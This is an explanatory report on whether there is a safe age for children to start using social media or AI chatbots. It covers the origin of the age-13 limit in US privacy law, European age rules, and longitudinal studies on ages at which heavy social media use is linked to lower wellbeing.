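# Is there a safe age for children to start using social media or AI chatbots?

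## What a safe starting age would mean

A parent of a ten-year-old has to decide whether to let the child open a social media account or talk to an AI chatbot. Parents often face this decision when the child gets a first phone. In the United Kingdom, 56% of ten-year-olds and 83% of eleven-year-olds have their own mobile phone, according to *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) from Ofcom, the country's communications regulator. Ofcom thinks the move to secondary school probably explains the jump. Most large services set a minimum age of 13. In Ofcom's survey, 83% of parents knew that social media services have minimum ages, but only 32% picked 13 as the usual one, and a quarter said they would let their child use a service before the minimum age.

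Governments have begun to set their own minimum ages, mostly 15 or 16, and some child-safety groups want a minimum of 18 for chatbots that act as friends. Which of these ages is safe depends on the service and even more on what "safe" means.

### Social media, general chatbots and companion chatbots

Social media are services such as Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat, where users hold accounts, post, follow others and see a feed. They attract children mainly because other children are there. *Banning social media for teens* (Pernegrova, 2026) reports that Nandi Vijayakumar, a researcher at Deakin University in Australia, credits social media with helping young people form an identity and stay close to friends. It also reports that some find a community online that they could not easily find nearby. But much of the trouble comes from the feed. In Ofcom's survey, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled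 seeing at least one kind of harmful content in the previous four weeks, most often bullying or hateful material, and they were most likely to have come across it in a personalised feed.

A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is an AI program that answers questions and does tasks in conversation. A child who talks to one doesn't meet strangers or classmates, so the danger is in the answers. *Children and Chatbots*, by New Zealand's media regulator, the Classification Office, says chatbots can spark curiosity and support learning but sometimes give false information, frightening or sexual material, or risky advice. In the survey for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 17% of American chatbot users aged 9 to 17 said a chatbot had produced something that was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those children had told a trusted adult.

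Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, are AI programs designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. They offer company to a bored or lonely child. The Classification Office worries that their warmth is imitation, that companies can design them to prolong conversations, and that a child who confides in one may stop going to friends and family. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, goes further in *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026), which holds that AI companionship is not safe for anyone under 18.

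Whether a chatbot serves as a companion depends on how a child uses it as much as on the product. In Common Sense Media's survey, 37% of the children who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. A ten-year-old who opens ChatGPT for help with fractions can go on to tell it about a quarrel at school, and a rule that covers only products sold as companions wouldn't apply to that conversation.

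### Four meanings of "safe"

People who argue about the right age often apply different tests without noticing.

One test is whether a service does measurable harm on average. Researchers compare the average wellbeing of children who use it with that of children who use it less or not at all. *Conceptualizing age-appropriate social media to support children's digital futures* (Livingstone and Sylwander, 2025), a review of the case for age limits, reports mixed results and small effects for social media. An average suits a government that must make one rule for millions of children, but it combines children whose use differs widely. Among British 8- to 14-year-olds, Ofcom found that the heaviest users spent almost six and a half hours a day online and the lightest 55 minutes.

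Parents tend to fear catastrophic harm to a few children rather than average effects. The *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones*, a report by 14 scholars for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists sexual exploitation, distress from bullying and premature death among such harms. The scholars treat these harms separately from average effects and complain, in the summary that DSIT published, that public debate often conflates the two. A larger group of children has difficulties short of catastrophe. According to World Health Organisation figures reported by Euronews (2026), 11% of adolescents across Europe, Central Asia and Canada showed problematic social media use (13% of girls and 9% of boys).

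"Safe if supervised" makes safety depend on what an adult does. Supervised use means use with a parent, carer or teacher present, or through an account that the adult controls. YouTube, for example, admits children under 13 through a supervised account with a parent's consent. The Classification Office considers chatbots safest for children when parents are involved. But parents may not manage much supervision in practice. In the EU Children's Participation Platform's *Eurobarometer survey on teen's screen use and mental health* (2026), parents put their teenagers' screen time on a school day at 3.4 hours, while the teenagers put it at 4.5.

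A service can also be "safe by design", meaning that it lacks features known to endanger children, so that safety does not depend on the user. In Kaye's *EU says 'time for change' on child social media safety*, Rachael Kent of King's College London names infinite scroll, push notifications and algorithmic feeds among the suspected features. By this standard, a safe starting age depends partly on the product, since a ten-year-old might be safe on one service while a seventeen-year-old is unsafe on another.

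A starting age can pass a test of average harm and fail a test of severe harm. Suppose 1,000 children join a social media service at 13. A year later, 600 feel no different, 390 are a little happier because they see more of their friends, and 10 have met an adult who blackmails them over intimate pictures. The group's average wellbeing may well have risen, despite the severe harm to the ten. Raising the age to 16 would protect the ten for three years but delay the benefit to the 390. Blocking messages from unknown adults might protect most of the ten without changing the age.

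Children of the same age also differ in how they use technology. Researchers at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia found that, among teenagers who got their first smartphone at 13, those who spent a lot of time on it had more depression, obesity and short sleep at 14.

### The forms an age rule can take

The simplest rule is a flat minimum age, below which no child may hold an account even with a parent's consent. In April 2026, Greece's prime minister announced such a rule for children under 15, to start in January 2027. A parental consent rule also sets an age, but lets younger children in if a parent agrees. The American children's privacy law of 1998 is written as a consent rule. It requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from a child under 13, but companies mostly avoided the cost of contacting parents by setting their minimum age at 13.

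Under staged access, a service opens more of its features to children as they grow older. A ten-year-old might be allowed to watch videos and message cousins, but have to wait some years for a public profile. The closest thing to a ready-made set of stages is in Britain's Children's Code, a set of 15 design standards in force since 2021, which sorts children into the age bands 0–5, 6–9, 10–12, 13–15 and 16–17. The regulator wrote the bands as guidance for designers, and they don't bar children from any service or feature. Livingstone and Sylwander ask at what age a platform should make a child's profile searchable or suggest new contacts, and find no academic consensus.

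They still favour gradual access, based on the principle of "evolving capacities" in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Under this principle, adults should give a child more independence as the child becomes able to use it, and keep protections in place up to 18. They argue that a ban is the opposite of enabling. They also concede the other side's main point, that a single fixed age may be easier to enforce than a judgement about each child's maturity.

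A flat minimum age, a parental consent rule and staged access all need age assurance, meaning any method of finding out a user's age, such as asking for a birth date, checking identity papers or estimating age from a face. The rules differ most in how much they let parents decide. The parent of a ten-year-old has no say under a flat minimum and makes the whole decision under a consent rule. Under staged access, the parent's say depends on how the stages are drawn.

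### How to read the studies

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from surveys, and a link found in a survey can have several explanations. *Smartphone Ownership and Eating Disorder Symptoms in Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example, although it is about phones, not social media or chatbots. Its sample was 8,957 children from a large American project that follows the same children for years.

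A cross-sectional study compares children at a single point in time. At age 12, 16.1% of children with a smartphone reported at least one symptom of an eating disorder, such as binge eating, compared with 11.3% of those without. A longitudinal study collects data from the same children again later. At 14, 24.2% of those who had owned a smartphone at 12 reported at least one symptom, compared with 15.5% of those who had not.

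The phones may not have caused either gap. Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates or distorts a link between them. The phone owners were further into puberty, which itself raises the risk of eating disorders, and they more often came from poorer homes. Nagata and colleagues adjusted for both differences, along with body weight, earlier depressive symptoms, parental monitoring and several other factors, and the owners' risk at 14 was still 1.49 times that of the others. They could not adjust for factors nobody had measured, such as why these parents bought the phone when they did.

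Reverse causation means that the supposed outcome is the cause. In Common Sense Media's survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media suggests that heavy use may crowd out better ways of coping, or that lonely children may go looking for someone to talk to, but a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. Longitudinal data help somewhat. Nagata and colleagues also adjusted for the symptoms each child already had at 12, which makes it less likely that early symptoms explain the later gap.

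A randomised study deals with both problems by letting chance decide who gets the phone or gives up the app, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Such studies are hard to run on children. Few parents would accept a random assignment for three years, a child who quits alone still has friends on the app, and a trial of a few hundred children is unlikely to detect a harm that affects one in a thousand. *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*, the 14 scholars' report published by the government, notes the lack of high-quality causal evidence in the field.

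The size of a risk matters as well as its cause, and news reports usually give relative figures. Axios' *Smartphones at age 12 linked to worse health* (2025) reported "31% higher odds" of depression among children who had a smartphone at 12. If 10 in 100 children without phones were depressed, that would mean about 3 more per 100. If only 1 in 100 were, it would mean about 3 more per 1,000. The risk difference per 100 children avoids this ambiguity. It is the number of extra cases among 100 children who have, for example, a smartphone, compared with 100 who do not. In the eating disorder study, the difference at age 14 is about 9 per 100 before adjustment. Applying the adjusted ratio to the non-owners' 15.5% gives roughly 8, with a margin of error from about 3 to 13.

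A large ratio can also go with a small difference. Phone owners were twice as likely as other children to tie their self-worth to their weight at 14. That sounds worse than 1.49 times as likely, but the raw difference was only about 4 children per 100.

### How early children start

Many children start using social media before 13, despite the rules. LSE's *European children's use, views and worries on age bans on social media* reports that 34% of 9- to 11-year-olds, 70% of 12- to 14-year-olds and 89% of 15- and 16-year-olds had a social media profile in a 2025 and 2026 survey of six European countries. In Britain, Ofcom found that 90% of 8- to 12-year-olds use at least one service with a minimum age of 13 or more. That figure overstates how many break the rules, because YouTube accounts for much of it and Ofcom could not tell which of those children had a supervised account, which the rules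 allow.

Chatbots have spread among young children within about four years. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports Common Sense Media's October 2026 survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, but only about a quarter used AI weekly or more. The share who had tried a chatbot was 36% at age 9, 55% at 11 and 73% by 13, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots. A separate Common Sense Media survey in March had found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds used chatbots. The two surveys used different samples and probably different questions, so the lower October figure is poor evidence of a decline.

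The largest recent source on time online is the Eurobarometer survey of June 2026, which interviewed 26,297 teenagers aged 13 to 18 across the European Union. They reported spending 4.5 hours online on a school day and 6.1 on a weekend day. Social media took up 2.6 hours a day, more than any other activity. Those who started using social media before the age of 10 reported 7.5 hours online on a weekend day, compared with 5.7 for those who started after 14.

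The European Commission's *Child safety online* (2026) presents the survey as confirming the "significant impact" of excessive screen time and social media on young people's health. That claim is too strong for a cross-sectional survey. Parents who allow an account at nine may also set few limits at fifteen, in which case their children would report long hours regardless of when they started. The teenagers' own opinions are also inconclusive. While 48% called social media good for their wellbeing and 18% called it bad, nearly one in three said it had left them stressed, sad or excluded. Tanya Notley, who studies digital media literacy at Western Sydney University, told Pernegrova that nothing in the survey shows a link between social media and mental health, and that "screen time" is too broad a measure because it includes television and homework.

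## Age 13, a privacy rule that became the usual limit

The minimum age of 13 on most services comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), an American law on consent for collecting children's data. Congress passed it in 1998, six years before Facebook launched.

### Why Congress chose 13

In March 1998, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, surveyed 212 commercial websites for children. Almost 90% collected personal information from children and only 1% got a parent's permission first, according to the FTC's *Protection of Children's Privacy on the World Wide Web* (1998), testimony to a Senate subcommittee. One site asked children whether they had received stocks or savings bonds as gifts, and from whom. Another let any adult read the email addresses of children who wanted a pen pal. The FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, argued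 that most young children could not judge whether to give out such information, and that their parents should decide. He also mentioned adults who made advances to children in chat rooms, but conceded there was little evidence linking commercial data collection to that problem.

Some lawmakers wanted to protect older children as well. Jargon (2022), in *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood*, reports that Edward Markey, then a congressman from Massachusetts, defined a child as anyone under 16 in his first bill. The U.S. Senate's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998* (1998), introduced that July by Richard Bryan and John McCain, used the same definition but required a parent's consent only for children under 13. For teenagers, a website would have had to notify the parents and give them a chance to stop the data collection. The final Act kept the Senate bill's consent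 age of 13 but dropped this weaker protection for teenagers.

Online retailers had objected to the higher age because they did not want to lose teenage customers. Civil liberties groups objected because they feared that teenagers who needed a parent's permission would be unable to look up birth control or abortion, or to find help if they were being abused. Kathryn Montgomery, whose Center for Media Education had campaigned for the law, told Jargon that she shared those concerns. In a speech transcribed by Vote Smart, the speaker, evidently Markey, described the result as a fallback, saying that if Congress would not protect adults or teenagers, it could at least protect children under 13.

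The choice of 13 came partly from practice in advertising regulation. Lee Peeler, a former FTC official who helped write the Act, told Jargon that regulators had used "under 12" as a rule of thumb since the 1970s, and that research on whether children can tell advertising from other content supported it. *An Examination of Children's Privacy* (Montgomery, 2010) also credits decades of research on younger children's vulnerability to marketing. But *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) says it is unclear exactly how regulators settled on 13. Markey, by then a senator, told Jargon that 13 was too young and that he knew it at the time.

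Whatever its exact influence, the research was about advertising. It could not have covered personalised social media feeds, which nobody had built yet.

### What the Act covers

The Act applies to commercial services aimed at children under 13, and to general services whose operators actually know that a particular user is under 13. Before collecting a child's name, photograph, location or other personal information, the operator must tell the parents what it collects and get their verifiable consent. Parents can later see the information, have it deleted and forbid further collection. A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation.

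The rule does not consider how mature a child is or how dangerous a service is. A parent may consent for a six-year-old, and a 13-year-old does not need anyone's consent. In its guide for businesses and parents, the FTC says the rule will not keep children away from pornography, because the law's purpose is to give parents control over data. It also says the rule will not stop children from lying about their age. A general-audience service does not have to ask visitors how old they are. If it asks in a neutral way, the operator may rely on a false answer until it learns the truth.

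The FTC has since updated the rule that puts the Act into practice. In 2013 it extended the definition of personal information to photographs, videos, precise location and the cookies that track people between websites. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, pushed unsuccessfully for a higher age at the time. According to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule* (2025), companies had until April 2026 to comply with the next major revision, made in 2025, whose changes include requiring companies to get parents' opt-in consent for targeted advertising.

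The age is set in the statute, so only Congress can change it. In 2019, Markey and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed extending the Act's protections to 13-, 14- and 15-year-olds. Congress was still considering amendments in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *COPPA 2.0 redline Senate vs. House* (2026), which compares the two chambers' bills, shows both 13 and 14 as cut-offs in the definition of a child.

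### How a consent rule became a ban

Websites made for children, such as Club Penguin and Webkinz, either limited their features or got a parent's consent, often by credit card. Most general services instead barred under-13s to avoid costs, fines and the trouble of handling children's data. They usually applied the limit to users everywhere, although the Act protects only children in the United States. In 2011 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company barred under-13s only because of the Act, and that younger children should be allowed to join.

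The change took the decision away from parents, whom the Act was supposed to put in control. It also hid the reason for the limit, as Harvard researchers warned the Senate in 2010 in a statement published as the Berkman Center's *COPPA Implemented Is Misinterpreted by Public*. They had interviewed American families over five years and, as Jargon recounts, found that parents and children thought the age requirement was a safety warning. Only the best-educated and most technically skilled parents knew it was related to privacy.

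### Parents who helped their children lie

In July 2011, boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents and guardians of children aged 10 to 14 about the limit. Among parents of ten-year-olds, 19% said the child had a Facebook account, compared with 32% for eleven-year-olds and 55% for twelve-year-olds. Someone had to enter a false date of birth to open these accounts.

Of the parents who knew at the time that their child was joining Facebook before 13, 68% helped to create the account. Among parents who had helped an under-age child, 90% knew that Facebook had a minimum age. However, 35% of the parents who knew of a minimum thought it was only a recommendation. When the researchers asked why the minimum existed, parents mentioned adult content, predators and maturity, and only two mentioned privacy.

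Of these parents, 89% still thought that Facebook should have a minimum age, and on average they suggested 14.9, almost two years above the real limit. Yet 78% could think of a reason to let their own child join a service early, such as schoolwork or keeping in touch with family, and half would allow it only under supervision. 93% said that parents should have the final say over their own child. Only 18% wanted the government to set a minimum age by law, while 48% preferred official age recommendations without a legal minimum, similar to film ratings.

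The respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join, and parents may not know about or admit to every account. The researchers weighted the answers to match the national population, and they point out that a survey of children from about the same time also found that roughly half of twelve-year-olds were on social networks. Facebook has since become much less popular with children, so the percentages are out of date.

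Boyd and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should avoid privacy rules based on age, but their paper contains some evidence that the limit had an effect. In the survey of children, 45% of twelve-year-olds who went online used a social network, compared with 82% of thirteen-year-olds. A European survey found that under-13s were generally more likely to use social networks in countries where the most popular one had no minimum age. Other differences between those ages and countries may explain part of this, but the limit probably delayed many children while others evaded it.

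Lying about age to open an account also affects children after they turn 13. A ten-year-old who registers as 13 will be listed as 18 at age 15, so any protections the service has for minors will end three years early unless the operator discovers the lie.

### Article 8 in Europe

The European Union also sets an age limit, in Article 8 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. When a company relies on consent to process personal data, a child must be at least 16 to consent alone, though each member state can lower that age to as little as 13. Below the national age, a parent must agree. The Netherlands kept 16, France chose 15 and Belgium chose 13. Children develop similarly in all three countries, so at least some of these ages must reflect political choices rather than a finding about development.

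A European teenager can therefore face two age thresholds on the same service. *A Minimum Age for Social Media* (Leerssen and van Hoboken, 2026) explains that in the Netherlands, platforms set a minimum age of 13 in their own contracts, and the GDPR then requires a parent's consent from 13 to 16. The first threshold now has some legal force too, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to effectively enforce the minimum age they have chosen. European regulators can thus hold companies to a limit they adopted to avoid a duty under American law. A separate European proposal would bar under-13s from social media by law.

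### What happens at sign-up

*Mind the Gap* (2025), a study by the European think tank Interface, tested account creation on eight services popular with minors: Discord, Fortnite, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok, Twitch and YouTube. All eight relied on the age the user typed in. YouTube and Fortnite had tools for parental consent, but a child could easily bypass them or they applied only after the account was created. The study also found that platforms avoid the question of consent by treating their use of a child's data as part of a contract, without checking whether the child is old enough under national law to make one.

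The tests covered only sign-up. Companies can also look for under-age users afterwards, and in 2011 an adviser to Facebook said that it removed 20,000 under-age people a day. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many came back with another false birthday. Still, the sign-up tests show that a determined ten-year-old can easily open an account.

American law had made better age checks legally risky. To find out whether a user is under 13, a company may need to collect a face scan or an identity document, and if the user turns out to be 12, it has collected a child's data without a parent's consent. FTC leaders acknowledged this problem at a workshop in January 2026, according to another law firm's summary, Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026). The next month the agency promised not to act against general-audience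 services that collect children's data without consent solely to check age, if they follow safeguards such as using the data for nothing else. The policy does not require companies to check ages. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Won't Bring Privacy Cases Over Age Verification Tech* (2026) reports that the commissioners approved it 2–0 and that the agency is considering further changes to the rule.

### Chatbots and Google's exception

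Most makers of general chatbots also adopted 13, although chatbots have little in common with the websites of 1998. OpenAI's terms in 2025 required ChatGPT users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission until 18. Google set the minimum age for Gemini at the age when a child may manage a Google account, which is 13 in the United States and higher in some European countries. Anthropic allowed only adults to use Claude. The same American privacy law applied to all three companies, and it evidently left them free to choose a higher age.

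In May 2025 Google emailed parents who supervise a child's account through Family Link, its parental control service, to say that Gemini would soon be available to children under 13. Google suggested using the chatbot for homework help and storytelling, but warned that Gemini makes mistakes and that children might come across content their parents would not want them to see. Parents could switch Gemini off, and Google said it would notify them when their child first used it and would not train its AI on these children's data.

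Google's plan was closer to what Congress had intended in 1998 than a ban on under-13s, because it left the decision with a parent. Fairplay and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, two American advocacy groups, asked Google to halt the plan and the FTC to investigate. They argued that a parent who has to switch a chatbot off has not given the prior consent that the Act requires. Google maintained that its approach complied with the Act. Much depends on whether a parent who once agreed to a supervised account, perhaps for email and videos, has also agreed to a chatbot that Google adds later.

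The groups also doubted that the product was suitable for young children at all. Parental consent cannot settle that, because a parent can meet every requirement of the 1998 Act without knowing how Gemini would answer a frightened eight-year-old. In September 2025, Common Sense Media rated Gemini's versions for under-13s and for teenagers "high risk". Its testers thought that both were essentially the adult product with extra safety features, and could still give children inappropriate material and unsafe mental health advice. Google answered that it had specific safeguards for users under 18 and had added more after finding that some responses were not working as intended.

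### Twelve and thirteen

In the United States, companies no longer need a parent's consent to collect a child's data once the child turns 13, unless another law applies, such as the newer state laws that require a parent's consent for older teenagers. Montgomery told the Senate in 2010 that ending this protection at 13 left adolescents exposed just when marketers were most interested in them, and that their greater sophistication did not make them immune to techniques designed to work without their noticing.

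Congress settled on 13 in a negotiation about data, with advertisers and civil liberties groups both opposing a higher age. A parent therefore cannot infer from the limit that a 13-year-old is ready for Instagram or ChatGPT, or that a 12-year-old is not. Thirteen may still be a reasonable age to start, but showing that would require comparing children who started at different ages, and Congress had no such comparison in 1998.

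## Studies that ask whether some ages are riskier for social media

Since 1998, researchers have collected some of the data that Congress lacked. A few studies have compared children who got social media or a smartphone at different ages, the comparison parents most want. The stronger studies, though, follow the same children through adolescence and test whether heavy use is more often followed by unhappiness at some ages than at others.

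Adolescence may contain a sensitive period for social media, meaning a stage of development when using it has a larger effect than it does earlier or later. This is plausible because around puberty, children become more attentive to what their peers think of them, while their ability to plan and to control their emotions is still developing.

### British girls at 11 to 13, British boys at 14 and 15

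The best-known study of whether social media is riskier at some ages is *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, by Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022). It used two British surveys with 84,011 participants. One was a household survey of 72,287 people aged 10 to 80, who answered up to seven times between 2011 and 2018. The other 11,724 participants were 13- and 14-year-olds from a study of children born around 2000. In the household survey, participants estimated how long they spent interacting with friends on social media on a normal weekday, in five categories from none to seven hours or more. They also rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7.

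The researchers first compared different people at a single point in time. The link between heavy use and low satisfaction was strongest in adolescence. Among 10- to 15-year-olds, satisfaction fell fairly steadily as hours rose, and girls who reported very high use were much less satisfied than boys who did. Among 16- to 21-year-olds, the heaviest and lightest users were less satisfied than those in between.

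Confounding is a problem here. Suppose Anna usually spends four hours a day on social media and rates her life 4, while Beth spends half an hour and rates hers 6. A difficult home might explain both Anna's heavier use and her lower rating. So the second part of the study compared each person with themselves. The researchers used about three yearly answers from each of 17,409 participants aged 10 to 21 to estimate that person's expected level of use and satisfaction. Then they calculated whether a year in which Anna used social media more than expected was followed by a year in which she was less satisfied than expected. This method largely removes the effect of a difficult home that stays equally difficult every year.

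Each figure in the table is the change in life satisfaction, in points on the seven-point scale, one year after social media use rose by one category. The brackets contain the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data.

| Age | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.12) | −0.06 (−0.16 to 0.05) |
| 11 | −0.11 (−0.21 to −0.02) | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.04) |
| 12 | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.07) | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.09) |
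| 13 | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.01) | −0.05 (−0.12 to 0.03) |
| 14 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.03) | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) |
| 15 | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.10) | −0.18 (−0.29 to −0.08) |
| 16 | −0.07 (−0.15 to 0.01) | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.10) |
| 17 | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.08) | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.09) |
| 18 | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.08) |
| 19 | −0.16 (−0.25 to −0.07) | −0.16 (−0.26 to −0.07) |
| 20 | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.03) | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

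The interval lies entirely below zero for girls at 11, 12 and 13, for boys at 14 and 15, and for both at 19. These are the "windows" in the paper's title. Girls' window might come first because they reach puberty earlier than boys. The link at 19 might be related to leaving home. Orben and colleagues call both explanations speculative because they had no data on puberty or on moving out.

The effects are small. If a 12-year-old girl goes from "less than an hour" to "1–3 hours" a day, the model predicts that her life satisfaction a year later will be 0.14 points lower. Few parents would notice such a change in one child, although small changes can add up over several years or across a large population.

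Seven of the 22 estimates are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so the pattern is probably not just noise. The ages at which it starts and ends are much less certain. The estimate for girls is −0.08 at 13, which is inside the window, and −0.07 at 16, which is outside it. Very few ten-year-olds were heavy users, so the estimate for that age doesn't show that social media is harmless at ten.

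The researchers list several assumptions that must hold for any of these figures to show the effect of social media. The hardest to accept is that nothing else changed in a child's life that affected both use and happiness. For example, a girl who falls out with her friends at 12 may spend more time online and be unhappier a year later. The figures also measure time spent on social media, not the age at which a child opened an account. The researchers grouped children without an account with those who had one but never used it to talk to friends.

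### Six more in every hundred in Melbourne

*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that covers more of what parents worry about, including depression and self-harm. The researchers followed 1,195 children from Melbourne schools who were about nine in 2012 and answered a survey every year until 2022. They tested whether social media use at ages 12 to 18 was linked to mental health one year later.

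Unlike the British team, they compared different children with each other. One group used social media for more than two hours on a school day, and the other used it for less than one hour. The researchers then adjusted for differences between the groups, including each child's sex, neighbourhood, earlier depression and anxiety, bullying, sleep, exercise, support from parents and previous social media use.

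After adjustment, 6.3 more adolescents per 100 had high depressive symptoms a year later in the heavy-use group than in the light-use group (interval 2.7 to 9.9), a risk ratio of 1.29. These figures imply that about 28 in 100 heavy users had high symptoms, compared with about 22 in 100 light users. "High" means scoring above a threshold on a questionnaire about the previous two weeks, which is not a diagnosis.

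If social media caused the whole difference and 100 heavy users cut down to less than an hour a day, about 22 of them would have high symptoms the next year instead of 28. Cutting down would therefore help about one in 16, or between one in 10 and one in 37 given the interval. If confounding explains the whole difference, cutting down would help none of them.

The differences were largest at ages 12 and 13. The next table shows how many more per 100 heavy users than per 100 light users had each problem a year later.

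| Problem a year later | Girls aged 12–13 | Boys aged 12–13 |
|---|---|---|
| High depressive symptoms | 10.8 (2.7 to 18.9) | 7.2 (0.7 to 13.7) |
| Poor wellbeing | 10.6 (2.8 to 18.4) | 6.2 (−1.1 to 13.4) |
| High anxiety symptoms | close to zero | 6.5 (0.7 to 12.3) |
| Self-harm | 6.6 (−0.1 to 13.2) | 7.1 (−1.3 to 15.4) |

Among the youngest girls, even those who used social media for one to two hours a day were more likely than light users to have poor wellbeing, by 8.2 per 100. At 14 and over, the researchers found differences for only some problems, and those differences were about half as large. Across ages 12 to 18, the extra risk of high depressive symptoms was similar for girls (6.7 per 100) and boys (5.8 per 100).

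Vijayakumar and colleagues conclude that policies to reduce heavy use would probably do the most good in early adolescence. This is a reasonable reading of their figures, but the contrast between younger and older adolescents is less certain than it looks. The interval around the estimate for depressive symptoms in the youngest girls runs from 2.7 to 18.9, so a true value half the estimate would also fit the data.

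The children were also all born at about the same time, so they reached each age in about the same year. They were 12 and 13 in about 2015 and 2016, and 17 and 18 during the pandemic. The decline with age might therefore partly reflect changes in the apps, or in what everyone else was doing during lockdowns.

The researchers put children who used social media for up to an hour and children who did not use it at all in the same light-use group, because there were too few of either to analyze separately. This is the most important limit for a debate about minimum ages. The results are about heavy use, and they can't show whether a 12-year-old with an account and a half-hour limit is worse off than one with no account.

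### Attempts to repeat the result

The Melbourne results broadly agree with the British ones for girls but conflict with them for boys. Boys in Melbourne were at greatest risk at 12 and 13, ages at which Orben and colleagues found no clear link in boys. The two teams measured different outcomes and made different comparisons, so both could be right.

Vijayakumar and colleagues also cite five earlier studies that followed adolescents over time and found no difference by age. Those studies analysed boys and girls together, which might have hidden the pattern if the sensitive ages differ by sex. But some of them found little effect of social media at any age. Colasante, Faulkner and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents' Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions*, describe one of these, an eight-year study in which adolescents who used social media more than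 usual in one year did not have more depressive symptoms the next. Colasante and colleagues conclude that, overall, the long-term studies show effects ranging from small to none.

American data give some support to the idea that the early years matter. *Social media use and depressive symptoms during early adolescence* (2025) covers 11,876 children and uses a method similar to the British study's. When children aged roughly 10 to 12 used social media more than their own average, they had more depressive symptoms the following year. Using it more than other children was not linked to more symptoms a year later. In the Melbourne study, however, differences between children did predict depression. The American study also had no older teenagers for comparison, so it cannot show that 10- to 12-year-olds are especially sensitive.

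In the longest follow-up, *Adolescent social media use and psychiatric outcomes*, Tsomokos (2025) compared how often 8,913 British children visited sites such as Facebook and Bebo at 11 with their psychological distress at 17. Children who had used such sites had 25% higher odds of serious distress, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for family income, the mother's mental health, the child's own earlier difficulties and other factors. The same was true of diagnosed depression or anxiety and of self-harm. After adjustment, the odds of attempted suicide were still 34% higher among those who had used social media.

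Tsomokos did find tiny indirect links through later bedtimes, unhappiness with one's looks and distrust of other people at 14. Six years is a long gap, and nearly all of these children probably joined social media during it, so the result is mainly evidence against lasting damage from an early start and doesn't rule out temporary harm, such as a bad year at 12.

### When staying off goes with lower wellbeing

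Ben Singh and colleagues at Adelaide University tested whether children who avoid social media do best at every age, as they would if it were simply harmful. They used data from about 101,000 Australian pupils in school years 4 to 12, surveyed between 2019 and 2022, and published the results in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2026.

McDonald reports in *Is social media bad for teen mental health?* that in years 4 to 6, when children are roughly 9 to 12, girls who did not use social media had the highest wellbeing. Boys of that age had similar wellbeing whether they used it moderately or not at all. From year 7 onwards, girls who used it moderately did best, and boys who did not use it did increasingly badly. By years 10 to 12, the odds of low wellbeing were three times as high for boys who used no social media as for boys who used it moderately. For girls, the odds were 1.8 times as high.

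In years 7 to 9, the heaviest users also had higher odds of low wellbeing than moderate users, 3.1 times as high for girls and 2.3 times as high for boys. In Adelaide University's *Social media sweet spot for Aussie teens*, Singh explains that younger children get enough company offline, whereas by the middle teens social media has become an important place to meet friends. He thinks helping teenagers find a middle ground may work better than a blanket ban.

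The categories were unusual, however. The survey counted only use between 3 pm and 6 pm on weekdays, a maximum of 15 hours a week. The heaviest users reported at least 12.5 hours, or an average of at least 2.5 hours each afternoon. "Moderate" users reported anything from a few minutes to just under 12.5 hours a week, and "non-users" might still have used social media in the evening.

The researchers also measured use and wellbeing in the same survey, so low wellbeing may lead to light use rather than result from it. For example, a 16-year-old with no friends has little reason to use Snapchat. Still, the results resemble the British comparison between people, in which the lightest users were less satisfied than moderate users only from age 16. Both suggest that waiting does a ten-year-old little harm and that the possible harm increases during secondary school.

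### Starting early and starting late

Only one of the recent studies directly examines the age at which children started using social media. For *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 in the weeks before the country's minimum age of 16 took effect. The 257 who had used social media had started at 11 on average. Those who started younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression.

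For each standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the values are) by which a child started later, anxiety scores were on average 1.23 points lower on a scale from 0 to 21, and depression scores were 0.93 points lower. If the standard deviation of the starting age were two years, for example, each year of delay would go with an anxiety score about 0.6 points lower. Starting age accounted for 5% of the variation in anxiety and 3% of the variation in depression.

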